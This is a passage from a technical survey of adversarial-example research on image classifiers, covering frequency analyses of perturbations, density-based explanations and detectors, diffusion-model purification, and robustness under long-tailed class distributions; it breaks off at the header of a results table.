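| PGD, 8/255 per pixel value | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, same budget | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, Euclidean length 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, same budget | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fooled the target network almost every time but rarely fooled a new one. Networks trained on the relabelled images learned from the visible content, as a person would, rather than from the perturbations. Weaknesses left over from a network's starting weights would behave this way. Nakkiran pictures the gradient as having a feature component along the image manifold and a random component off it, and he thinks his attack uses the random one. The transfer results fit this picture, but he didn't measure how far his perturbations were from the manifold.

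His PGD results also complicate the original finding. With the limit of 8/255, the new network gave the shifted label more often than the true one, so it relied more on the visible content than on the perturbations. With the Euclidean limit, it gave the true label more often. Engstrom and colleagues report that their networks relied more on the perturbations. How strongly a network prefers fragile features seems to depend on the attack that produced the training set.

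Nakkiran also gives an example in which the data have no fragile features. The images are all black or all white, with a little random noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. With black as −1 and white as +1, a simple linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. But after a ResNet-18 was trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including most of the wrong ones, a perturbation of just 0.01 changed its predictions on almost all test images. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, so the fragility came from fitting the noise.

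Engstrom and colleagues accept these results and say they never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They claim that fixing faults such as overfitting won't remove the vulnerability as long as the data contain useful but fragile features. This weaker claim is well supported. PGD perturbations usually seem to involve both useful features and faults, since they often transfer and a new network can learn from them, but an attacker can also create perturbations without the useful features that networks share.

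### Moving the information to other frequencies

The relabelling experiments show that some perturbations contain useful features, but not which frequencies contain them. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) moved these features to different frequencies and measured the effect on the decision boundary.

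Their measure is the margin, the length of the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class when the attacker may use only a given set of directions S:

$$m_S(x) = \min_{\delta \in S} \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{such that the class of } x+\delta \text{ differs from that of } x$$

They estimated it with the DeepFool attack. For images, each set S was a small group of neighbouring cosine waves. The groups for a given data set were all the same size, so low and high frequencies can be compared directly.

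Networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet had small margins at low frequencies and large ones at high frequencies. On CIFAR-10, the margins were much more even across the spectrum. An ordinary ImageNet network is therefore easier to fool with a few low-frequency waves than with the same number of high-frequency ones. The opposite would be expected if networks were generally more vulnerable to changes in fine detail.

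To find out whether the images or the architecture caused this pattern, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues reversed the order of the cosine coefficients in every image, so that the lowest frequency became the highest and vice versa. The images contained the same information, but a smooth sky was now a fine, rapidly alternating texture. When they trained the same architectures on the reversed images, the small margins on MNIST and ImageNet moved to the high frequencies. Most of the pattern followed the data, though the architecture may still have had some influence, since the new pattern wasn't an exact mirror image of the old one.

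In another experiment, they removed the high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training images, keeping only the lowest half of the cosine frequencies in each direction. A network trained on these images had large margins at the missing frequencies and got 89.67% of the ordinary test images right, about three percentage points fewer than a network trained on complete images. The network trained on complete images got only 27.45% of the filtered test images right, so it had learned to depend on fine detail, even though a network can classify the images almost as accurately without it.

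The network's margins at high frequencies also grew when, after training on complete images, it was trained for a few more passes on filtered ones. Its boundary seems to stay close in those directions only while the training images contain features there that distinguish the classes.

This appears to conflict with the account of leftover weights, on which directions without data should remain weak. But large margins in many small groups of waves can add up to a small margin overall. For a linear classifier, separate groups of directions with margins $m_1, m_2, \dots$ combine as

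$$\frac{1}{m^2} = \frac{1}{m_1^2} + \frac{1}{m_2^2} + \cdots$$

A hundred groups with a margin of 10 each thus have a combined margin of only 1. The same effect appears in a synthetic data set that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used, in which one direction out of 100 separates the classes and the rest are noise. The median margin was 2.5 in the useful direction. It was 102 in a group of three useless directions, but fell to 12.4 when the attacker could combine all 99. Their experiments show convincingly that margins are smaller in useful directions than in useless ones, but not that an attacker can ignore the useless ones.

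Another of their synthetic data sets shows that usefulness alone doesn't determine which features a network learns. Two coordinates each separate the classes perfectly. In the first, the classes lie at a distance ε on either side of zero. In the second, they alternate in stripes 10 units apart. When ε was below 0.2, the network used the stripes and almost ignored the first coordinate. When ε rose above about 0.5, it switched abruptly to the first coordinate. This rule was simpler but much more fragile, because its boundary was only about half a unit from the points, whereas a boundary between the stripes could be 5 units from every point.

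### Attacks that use only low frequencies

If ImageNet networks rely heavily on coarse features, attackers should be able to fool them without changing fine detail. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (*Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, 2018) first tested this with random noise on a ResNet-50. Noise made only of low-frequency cosine waves changed the prediction more often than ordinary pixel noise of the same size. The most effective noise used the lowest eighth of the frequencies horizontally and vertically, or 1/64 of all the waves.

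They then ran the Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses the network's gradients, and confined it to progressively smaller blocks of low frequencies.

| Share of frequencies kept in each direction | Values the attacker could change | Success | Mean squared size of the change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 150,528 | 100% | 0.000028 |
| 1/8 | 2,352 | 100% | 0.000069 |
| 1/16 | 588 | 95.5% | 0.00016 |
| 1/32 | 147 | 56.0% | 0.00016 |

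When the attack was restricted to the lowest eighth of frequencies in each direction, the squared size of the perturbation was about 2.5 times that of the unrestricted attack. It would have been 64 times as large if the network had been equally sensitive to every wave and the boundary had been flat. These low-frequency waves are 1.6% of the total, but if the boundary is flat, they account for about 40% of the squared gradient. This is a strong concentration at low frequencies, but more than half of the sensitivity is elsewhere.

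Low frequencies are especially useful to attackers who can't see the gradient and have to try random changes. Guo and colleagues restricted one such method, the boundary attack, to low frequencies and cut the number of queries it needed by a factor of about four. They fooled Google's image recognition service with about 1,000 queries. The restricted attacks also got past JPEG compression, which mainly removes high frequencies.

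The smaller search space can't be the whole explanation for this success. In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) confined an attack on ImageNet to low, middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies. The low-frequency version did best in all their tests, including against random selections with the same number of waves, which reduce the search space equally.

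However, the low-frequency attack by Sharma and colleagues had an advantage over the unrestricted one mainly against defended networks. It was weaker against an ordinarily trained network. They also found that low-frequency perturbations are visible at their budget of 16/255, four times the usual one for ImageNet. The results didn't carry over to CIFAR-10, which they attributed to its small images.

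### How the data set and the architecture change the answer

Maiya and colleagues compared data sets by measuring the perturbation gradient, their term for how much the network's largest output changes when each part of the perturbation changes. They transformed this gradient into cosine frequencies and averaged it over the validation images. For ordinarily trained networks, it was strongest at high frequencies on CIFAR-10 but at low to middle frequencies on TinyImageNet and ImageNet.

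They also confined PGD to one frequency at a time. High-frequency attacks lowered the network's accuracy the most on CIFAR-10, while lower-frequency attacks did so on the other two data sets. A version of AutoAttack confined to wider bands gave the same pattern. The attacks weren't perfectly confined, because taking the sign of each gradient entry spreads some energy to other frequencies. But the perturbation gradients showed a similar pattern under an attack with a Euclidean limit, which doesn't need that step. Maiya and colleagues note that some of their observations overlap with those in *Impact of spatial frequency based constraints on adversarial robustness* (2021), by Bernhard and colleagues.

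Image size might explain why perturbations look high-frequency on one data set and low-frequency on another. A wave that repeats 16 times across the picture is the finest detail a CIFAR-10 image can contain, but it is coarse in a photograph 224 pixels wide, so "high" on one data set could mean the same patterns as "low" on the other. Maiya and colleagues shrank the ImageNet and TinyImageNet pictures, retrained the networks, and reported similar behaviour. This is evidence against image size as the full explanation, including for CIFAR-10, where Sharma's group had proposed it.

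Testing the feature view requires measuring which frequencies a network uses separately from which frequencies attacks exploit, because otherwise any attack spectrum would fit the view. Maiya and colleagues measured frequency use by randomly deleting parts of a frequency band from the training images. Deleting 90% of the lowest quarter of the frequencies reduced accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Deleting most of the highest quarter made almost no difference on the two larger data sets. Networks thus seem to be vulnerable at roughly the frequencies they need for the task, as the view predicts.

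Maiya and colleagues attribute the differences to the data set alone, but the architectures they compared, ResNet-18 and VGG-16, are both convolutional. Architecture made a clear difference in the filtering experiments by Chen and colleagues. When only low frequencies remained, the accuracy gap between clean and attacked images was close to zero for convolutional networks but already 10 to 20 percentage points for transformers. The contrast was similar across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

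Chen and colleagues also exchanged frequencies between clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images, which keeps the image complete, whereas filtering blurs it while removing part of the perturbation. For an ordinary ResNet-18, the middle and high frequencies of the attacked image again caused most of the loss in accuracy. Both results are consistent with the view that perturbations follow features if different architectures learn different features from the same images. In that case, the data set alone can't determine the spectrum of the perturbations.

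*Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* divides the spectrum differently, using wavelet packets. This method splits an image into a low and a high band, then splits each band again, giving eight bands after three rounds. The paper measures the cosine similarity between each band of an attacked image and the same band of the clean image, where a lower value means a greater relative change. Similarity was lowest in the second band from the bottom of the spectrum. This band is the upper half of the lowest quarter, and the paper calls it a high-frequency part of a low-frequency band.

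Cosine similarity depends on how much energy the clean image has in a band as well as on the perturbation. If the two are unrelated, a perturbation with energy P in a band where the image has energy E gives a similarity of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + P/E}}$$

A perturbation with equal energy in every band would therefore change the faintest bands the most, and these are normally the highest-frequency ones. The greatest change was instead near the low end, so faintness alone can't explain it. But the second-greatest change was in the upper half of the spectrum, so the perturbations weren't confined to low frequencies.

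The paper's attack, which combines the lowest band with these two, succeeded 99% of the time on average. It did better than attacks on a single band, perhaps partly because three bands give an attacker more options than one.

### Why the ImageNet results disagree

Lin and colleagues reported that networks trained on ImageNet are mostly sensitive to high frequencies, while Maiya and colleagues found the greatest sensitivity at low to middle frequencies. These two studies and the others that used large or medium-sized photographs measured different things.

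| Study | Measurement | Where sensitivity was greatest |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Waves ranked by their part of the loss gradient in each image | Mostly high |
| Maiya and colleagues | Average gradient of the largest output, and accuracy under attack at one frequency at a time | Low to middle |
| Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues | Distance to the boundary within equal-sized groups of waves | Low |
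| Sharma and colleagues | Success of attacks confined to part of the spectrum | Low |
| Chen and colleagues, on Tiny ImageNet | Accuracy after removing frequencies from finished adversarial examples | Middle and high for convolutional networks, low and middle for transformers |

The two groups disagree partly because they define low and high frequencies differently. On the 8 × 8 grid of cosine frequencies that Maiya and colleagues use, only about four of the 64 frequencies would count as low under Lin and colleagues' definition. Nearly all the frequencies that Maiya and colleagues call low are therefore high by that definition, and a network most sensitive to frequencies a third of the way from the lowest to the highest would fit both groups' descriptions.

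The number of waves also matters, because there are more at higher frequencies. In a circular spectrum, the inner half of the radius contains a quarter of the waves. If each of these has twice the squared gradient of a wave in the outer half, the outer half still has 60% of the total squared gradient, because it has three times as many waves. An attacker limited to one wave should choose a low frequency, but an unrestricted perturbation that follows the gradient would have most of its energy at high frequencies.

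This helps to reconcile the results for convolutional networks on Tiny ImageNet. Maiya and colleagues attacked single frequencies, so middle and high frequencies gained no advantage from being more numerous. Chen and colleagues filtered perturbations from unrestricted attacks, which could use the whole spectrum. In an unrestricted attack, middle and high frequencies together can cause most of the damage even if each is less effective on its own.

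Lin and colleagues' ranking needs the same correction, because nearly all the waves fall on the high-frequency side of their boundary. A fair comparison would use the average squared gradient per wave at each radius.

Some of the conflict remains after the correction, because waves with much larger gradients than the rest would top the ranking even if there were few of them. Guo and colleagues' block of frequencies lies entirely inside Lin and colleagues' low-frequency region. If that block had 40% of the squared gradient, its waves should have topped the ranking much more often than Lin and colleagues found.

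The two results could both be right, because the gradient describes only an infinitesimal step away from an image. If the gradient changes direction quickly at high frequencies but slowly at low ones, a low-frequency perturbation can keep building up its effect after a high-frequency one has stopped working. Low frequencies would then look more important in attacks than in gradients. Maiya and colleagues adjusted the contrast of their maps of perturbation gradients in a way that shows which frequencies matter more but not by how much.

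The results from equal-sized groups of waves and from confined attacks are better evidence about where an ImageNet network is easiest to fool, because they measure actual changes of class. They suggest that ordinary convolutional networks are easiest to fool at low frequencies. The same network can still have adversarial perturbations with most of their energy at what Lin and colleagues call high frequencies, because most of the waves are there.

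## Whether low probability is what makes an input adversarial

Low probability isn't what makes an image adversarial, because networks don't generally misclassify improbable images and adversarial examples aren't always improbable. But attacked images may be improbable often enough for density to be useful, and several defences depend on this.

### Improbable images that networks classify correctly

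In the *PixelDefend* experiments, random noise within the attack's limit made nearly all test images improbable but caused few additional errors. The noise and the attack probably had similar spectra too, because PGD perturbations against ordinary CIFAR-10 networks have a nearly flat spectrum, as white noise does. A stricter control would take a real adversarial perturbation and randomly shift the peaks of its component waves while keeping each wave's strength. This would preserve the perturbation's Euclidean length and spectrum.

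An adversarial perturbation differs from random noise mainly in its direction. If the decision boundary is flat, a perturbation of length L that points straight at it brings the image closer by L. Random noise of the same length moves the image towards or away from the boundary by only about L/√n in n dimensions, which is 55 times less for a CIFAR-10 image.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use this geometry to relate errors on noisy images to adversarial examples. Suppose we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value of an image, and a classifier with a flat boundary gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong. Only the part of the noise that points at the boundary matters, and its standard deviation is σ regardless of the number of dimensions. The distance from the clean image to the nearest error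 is therefore

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below t. For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is about 0.23 away. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far, and the classifier gets 99% of these copies right.

The correctly classified noisy copies are strong evidence that low density isn't sufficient to make an input adversarial. In the Gaussian model of image density, the expected drop in log density grows with the square of the perturbation's length. If the noise and the adversarial perturbation both have flat spectra, the noisy copies lose over 500 times as much log density as the adversarial example.

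Real networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that causes a 1% error rate and used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most images were close to the predicted line. The adversarially trained network deviated most, and its nearest errors were farther away than predicted.

The formula can still fail for single images. Noise with σ = 0.08 caused a picture of a panda to be labeled "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. From that rate, the formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. But an attack that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024. The formula would predict that distance only if the noise caused the error about 38% of the time.

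Low density can still matter despite these results. Noisy images lie where there are few or no training images, and in high dimensions even a small error rate on them implies that some misclassified image lies close to the clean one. A low error rate in a low-density region can therefore be enough to make a network vulnerable.

If adversarial examples result from a lack of training examples, training on noisy images should help. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with noise of σ = 0.15. It classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images. Training on noise also made networks more robust to attacks, though less so than adversarial training. These results don't refute the explanation, because no practical number of noisy copies can cover a region with 3,072 dimensions.

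### Adversarial examples on the manifold

An attacker can also look for errors without leaving the manifold. Stutz and colleagues did this by changing the numbers that generate an image instead of its pixels. In FONTS, their data set with a known manifold, a decoder turns a code z of six numbers into an image of a letter. The attack searches for a small change ζ to the code:

$$\max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta} L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)),\, y\big)$$

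If the code stays within its allowed ranges, the resulting image is one the data set could contain. For handwritten characters and photographs of clothes, they trained a separate generative model on each class and used it in place of the unknown manifold. They counted an example as adversarial only if its true class stayed the same.

Stutz and colleagues found on-manifold adversarial examples on every data set they tried, although these were much harder to find than ordinary ones and usually changed the pixels more. One attack removed the tail of a handwritten 8, and another removed the collar of a pullover. Unlike ordinary attacks, these succeeded less often when the network was trained on more images, and their success rate fell roughly in step with the test error. They conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, the same kind of mistake that a network makes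 on a test set, except that the attack searches for them.

Salvatore and colleagues cite this result as evidence that leaving the manifold can't fully explain adversarial examples. The evidence is clearest for FONTS. For the other datasets, a model only approximates the manifold, and some of the altered letters look so irregular that they probably lie off the true manifold. An image on the manifold can also have low density, for example if it shows a rare style of handwriting.

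### A data set with known density

*Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) avoids both problems by using artificial data with a known density. Each input is a point in 500 dimensions that lies on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier predicts which sphere the point is on. Points are spread uniformly over each sphere, so all points on the inner sphere are equally probable.

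"Adversarial Spheres" trained a network with two hidden layers to classify points drawn uniformly from two concentric spheres. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million random test points. The paper then ran PGD from points on the inner sphere, pulling each step back to the sphere's surface. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18, less than the gap of 0.3 between the spheres. The closest pair among 10,000 random points on the inner sphere was 1.25 apart. Because sampling is uniform, these adversarial examples are no less probable than the correctly classified points around them, so an input doesn't need low probability to be adversarial.

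A theorem explains why such rare errors are so close to most points. For a given error rate μ on the inner sphere, the errors are farthest from a typical point if they all lie in a single cap around one pole. In 500 dimensions, however, nearly all of the sphere's surface is close to the equator. A cap that contains 1% of the surface starts only about 0.10 above it. For any classifier in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most about

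$$d \approx \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

To double this distance from 0.10 to 0.21, the error rate must fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000. Several networks with very different architectures came close to this limit.

Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network whose boundary is an ellipsoid, which makes its mistakes easy to see:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i z_i^2 = 1$$

Here z is a rotated version of the input. The network makes no errors if every coefficient $\alpha_i$ lies between 0.59 and 1. After the network was trained on a million points, most coefficients were outside this range, yet random testing found no errors. A typical point spreads its length over all 500 axes, so the effects of the out-of-range coefficients average out. But an attacker can move the point along the sphere towards the axes with coefficients above 1.

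A classifier can avoid errors on this data set. With unlimited training data, the ellipsoid network learned a perfect boundary. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) constructs a feature for the same kind of data that allows near-perfect classification even under attack. The theorem applies only to classifiers that make errors on the inner sphere, and those errors must be close to most points there.

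The theorem also doesn't carry over directly to images. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contains 1% of the images but lies 6.59 away from a typical image. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away on average. Real networks are therefore much more vulnerable than their test error requires, and *Adversarial Spheres* doesn't explain that difference.

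### Detectors that look for improbable inputs

A detector that flags improbable inputs could work if most adversarial examples are improbable, even if they don't have to be. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten proposed detectors, several of which compare an input with the distribution of natural images.

One detector used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which images vary most and least. On MNIST, attacked images had unusually large components in the low-variance directions, as the off-manifold view predicts. But those directions consisted mostly of border pixels, which are almost always black in MNIST, and attacks made them slightly brighter. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between attacked and clean images.

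Another detector, by Feinman and colleagues, estimates density from the activations F(x) in the network's last hidden layer. It compares an input with the training images $X_t$ of the class that the network assigns to it:

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{s \in X_t} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|F(x)-F(s)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

On CIFAR-10, the detector gave 80% of adversarial examples a higher score than the images they came from. This is probably because the attack pushes the activations towards those of the target class, and the detector then compares them with that class. An adversarial example can therefore have low density in pixel space and high density in the network's features.

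This detector caught ordinary attacks on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner then added a penalty to the attack for any adversarial example that scored below the median of the training images. The new attack evaded the detector, but the average Euclidean length of the perturbation rose from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to start noticing it.

*GeoDetect* (2026) applies this idea to CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a common space. In that space, attacked images have more energy in directions where clean images usually have little, and ten principal components reconstruct them less accurately. This finding describes only the examples that those attacks produced. An attacker could add the reconstruction error to the attack's objective, much as Carlini and Wagner did with Feinman's score.

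### Why likelihoods mislead

Detectors that use pixel density need a model of natural images, and such a model can assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar images than to images like those it was trained on. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a generative model that computes exact likelihoods, on CIFAR-10. Glow needed 3.46 bits per value to encode CIFAR-10 test images but only 2.39 for photographs of house numbers, which were not in its training data. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood, and over the 3,072 values in an image, the difference favours the house numbers by about 3,300 bits. PixelCNN, the model behind PixelDefend, also assigned the house numbers higher likelihoods.

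For one type of model, Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the difference to the location and variance of the data and to the curvature of the model's density. The Gaussian model shows how variance can have this effect. It gives its highest density to the average image, which is a blur. If we move a typical CIFAR-10 image halfway toward that average, the sum of squares in the log density falls to a quarter, and encoding the image takes about 0.54 fewer bits per value. The faded image is more probable under the model, although few photographs look like it.

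These results make a fixed likelihood threshold unreliable for recognising unfamiliar images. They matter less when comparing an image with its own attacked copy, since the two have almost the same contrast and content. The lower likelihoods that PixelCNN assigned to attacked images therefore remain good evidence about those attacks. But a low likelihood can't show whether an image is improbable because it was attacked or because the original photo was unusual.

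### Cleaning images with diffusion models

PixelDefend cleans images by moving them towards higher density, but this largely failed once attackers targeted the cleaning step as well. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) confirmed this with an attack that needs no gradients through the defence. Accuracy was 75% against adversarial examples transferred from another model, but only 10% under this attack.

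Diffusion models revived the approach. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which adds a moderate amount of noise to an image and then uses a diffusion model to remove it step by step. A standard form of the noising step is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}\,\xi$$

where ξ is Gaussian noise and a smaller $\bar\alpha$ means more of it. The noise should hide the perturbation, and the diffusion model should then return the image to where natural images are common. Nie and colleagues reported better results than existing defences on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a collection of celebrity faces, often by a large margin.

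The noise can mask the change to each value without hiding the perturbation as a whole. Suppose $\bar\alpha$ is 0.9 and brightness runs from −1 to 1. The noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32 per value, five times the change that an attack at 8/255 makes to each value. But across all 3,072 values, the perturbation has a length of about 3.3, ten times the standard deviation of the noise in that direction, so it survives unless the denoising removes it. More noise would hide it better but would also destroy more of the image. *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes this trade-off, and *NADD* (2026) argues that diffusion purifiers, to preserve clean images, often use too little noise to withstand strong attacks.

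The first results also depended on how researchers ran the attacks. A common shortcut, BPDA, runs the real defence on the image but computes gradients as if the defence had left the image unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that this works for mild filters but not for diffusion models, which substantially alter even clean images. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 81.5% under BPDA but 46.8% under an attack that followed gradients through the whole defence. That is close to the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017 for adversarial training under PGD. AutoAttack, the standard test, was less effective against these purifiers than PGD with gradients averaged over many random draws of the noise, so it can overestimate their robustness.

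An accuracy of 46.8% is still far above that of an undefended network, but it may not come from moving images back to the manifold. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested purifiers against an attacker who knew exactly which random noise the defence would use, and found that the purifiers could do little to remove the perturbations. The paper concludes that their robustness comes mainly from randomness, which prevents the attacker from finding an effective direction.

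*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that purified images were farther from the clean originals than the attacked images were. Purification therefore doesn't simply reverse the attack, but it could still return images to the manifold, because a purifier could produce a natural image whose fine detail differs from the original's.

Later work has adopted stronger tests but hasn't settled how well these defences work. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) uses gradients from a shortened denoising process in all its experiments, because the 2023 evaluation found that they make attacks stronger. *Keep It Real* (2025) warns that making gradients take more computation doesn't make a defence robust.

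The most serious recent challenge is DiffBreak, an attack by Kassis and colleagues that makes low-frequency changes and uses a measure of perceived similarity to keep them subtle. When *TARO* (2026) tested it against two standard forms of diffusion purification, their accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.0%. The perturbations are hard for a denoiser to remove because they stay closer to the statistics of natural images. DiffBreak has no fixed limit on how much it can change each pixel, so this figure isn't comparable with the 46.8%. The purifier proposed in *TARO* did much better, though its developers ran that test themselves.

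*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) extends purification beyond small pictures to web-shop pages that AI agents view as images. Robustness came from the overall noise level, and adjusting the noise to each input did not improve it. Simpler transformations failed against attackers who knew about them. Accuracy fell from 40.0% to 8.3% with JPEG compression and from 39.6% to 12.1% with added Gaussian noise.

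### What a broken detector proves

An attacker who evades a density-based detector has found adversarial examples with high enough density under the detector's model to pass, so not every adversarial example has low density under that model. This doesn't show where ordinary adversarial examples lie, because the attacker deliberately looked for different ones. It is also weak evidence about the true density of images, which the model may estimate badly.

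An attack on Defense-GAN illustrates the difference. This defence replaces each MNIST image with a similar one from a generative model. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes misclassified images that the generator can produce, so even a perfect version of the defence would leave them unchanged. These images are on the generator's manifold, but the generator may produce images that nobody would write by hand. The actual defence didn't reproduce such images exactly, and a separate attack on it succeeded only 45% of the time.

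If a detector catches attacks that were not designed to evade it, those attacks leave a recognisable trace, but the trace may be incidental, like the brightened border pixels in MNIST. The extra distortion needed to avoid detection is more informative. Evading Feinman's detector on MNIST made the perturbation almost twice as long, so attacks there can use smaller perturbations if they enter regions where the detector's density is low. On CIFAR-10, the detector already gave most adversarial examples a higher density than the original images, even though the attacks did not try to evade it.

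## Whether rare classes and rare examples are more vulnerable

If errors near natural images come from a lack of training examples, attacks should succeed more often on classes with few examples. Researchers test this on long-tailed versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, made by removing training images until each class is smaller than the last by a constant factor. At an imbalance ratio of 50, CIFAR-10-LT has 5,000 aeroplanes, 100 trucks and about 14,000 images in all. The test set usually has the same number of images in each class.

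Class imbalance can't be the main cause of adversarial examples, because ordinary networks trained on balanced data already fail almost completely under attack. In *Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10-LT, a long-tailed version of CIFAR-10, and a PGD attack at 8/255 cut its accuracy from 77.2% to zero. Because accuracy under such an attack is zero for every class, most comparisons between head and tail classes use adversarially trained networks.

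### Poorly learned or easy to attack

A rare class can have low robust accuracy because the network misclassifies its clean images, or because attacks succeed on the images it gets right. Wu and colleagues separate the two:

$$A_{\text{rob}} = A_{\text{nat}} - R_{\text{bdy}}$$

Here $A_{\text{nat}}$ is clean accuracy, and the boundary error $R_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly before an attack but incorrectly after it. Suppose a network recognises 90 of 100 dogs and an attack changes 50 of those answers, while it recognises 30 of 100 otters and the attack changes 20. The boundary error is 50% for dogs and 20% for otters, but the attack succeeded on 56% of the recognised dogs and 67% of the recognised otters. The success rate among recognised images is the fairer comparison, because a badly learned class has a small boundary error when it has few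 correct answers to lose.

Cho, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation*, report results for a ResNet-18 trained adversarially on CIFAR-10-LT with an imbalance ratio of 50. Its accuracy across all classes was 52.7% on clean images and 29.3% under PGD, compared with 12.7% and 1.0% in the tail classes. The model misclassified 87% of tail images without an attack and 99% under attack, so most of its failures in the tail were ordinary errors. Its few correct answers there were also unusually easy to change. Only about 8% survived the attack, compared with about 56% of correct answers across all classes.

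This low survival rate doesn't have to mean that tail images are fragile in themselves. Cho and colleagues analyse two classes whose n measurements each follow a normal distribution with variance 1, centred on +η for the head class and −η for the tail class. The head class is r times as common. If a classifier minimises the average error under attacks of size ε, the tail's error under attack is

$$\Phi\left(-\sqrt{n}\,(\eta-\epsilon) + \frac{\ln r}{2\sqrt{n}\,(\eta-\epsilon)}\right)$$

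The second term comes from the imbalance, which pushes the boundary towards the tail class. For a classifier that minimises ordinary error, this term's denominator has η in place of η − ε, so the push is weaker. Adversarial training makes the classes look closer together, so each image is weaker evidence of its class and class frequency has more influence.

With two measurements, η = 1 and ε = 0.5, the tail's error under attack is 24% when the classes are equally common. When the head is five times as common as the tail, the tail's error rises to 45% with ordinary training and 67% with adversarial training. Adversarial training lowers the head's error from 10% to 3%, so the average error still falls. Cho and colleagues likewise found that, under a weak attack of 2/255, adversarial training made real networks on CIFAR-10-LT more robust overall but less robust in the tail.

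A misplaced boundary alone can make a rare class look fragile. The two classes in this model have the same shape and spread, but the boundary's position gives the head class an advantage. At a ratio of 5, 55% of the correctly classified tail points survive an attack on the adversarially trained classifier, compared with 97% of the head points.

Wu and colleagues tried to separate the effect of imbalance from the effect of having less data by training on a smaller balanced set with as many images as CIFAR-10-LT. Every class did worse than with the full data set. When they trained on the long-tailed set, accuracy fell from head to tail, and head classes were more robust than in the balanced runs, which is consistent with a decision boundary that favours them. But the smaller balanced set has about 1,400 images in each class, while the smallest class in CIFAR-10-LT has 100, so the comparison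 controls for the total amount of data but not for the amount in a tail class.

Classes also differ in difficulty. Wu and colleagues found that birds, cats and deer were clearly less robust than the rest even when the data was balanced. In CIFAR-10-LT, cats have over 13 times as many training images as trucks, yet cats were still the least robust class in the experiments in *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (Yue, Mou and colleagues, 2024).

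### Correcting scores by class frequency

If the problem is a misplaced boundary, moving it should help. The most common way is the balanced softmax, which adds a bonus for class size to each class's score $z_i$ during training:

$$L = -\log \frac{n_y^{\tau}\, e^{z_y}}{\sum_i n_i^{\tau}\, e^{z_i}}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of training images in class i, and τ, usually 1, sets the strength of the correction. Suppose there are 5,000 dogs and 50 otters, and the network gives both classes the same score for a picture of an otter. The ordinary softmax assigns each class a probability of 50%. The balanced version assigns 99% to "dog", which is the share of training images that are dogs, and the loss rises from 0.69 to 4.6. To bring "otter" up to 50%, the network has to score it 4.6 higher than "dog". At test time the correction is removed, and the same lead gives "otter" a probability of 99%.

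The network thus learns how well the picture fits each class, while the formula accounts for how common the class is. Another option is to subtract the same bonus from the network's scores after ordinary adversarial training. Wu and colleagues tried both, along with many other methods for unbalanced data. These are some of their results on CIFAR-10-LT at a ratio of 50.

| Method, combined with adversarial training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Clean minus AutoAttack |
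|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
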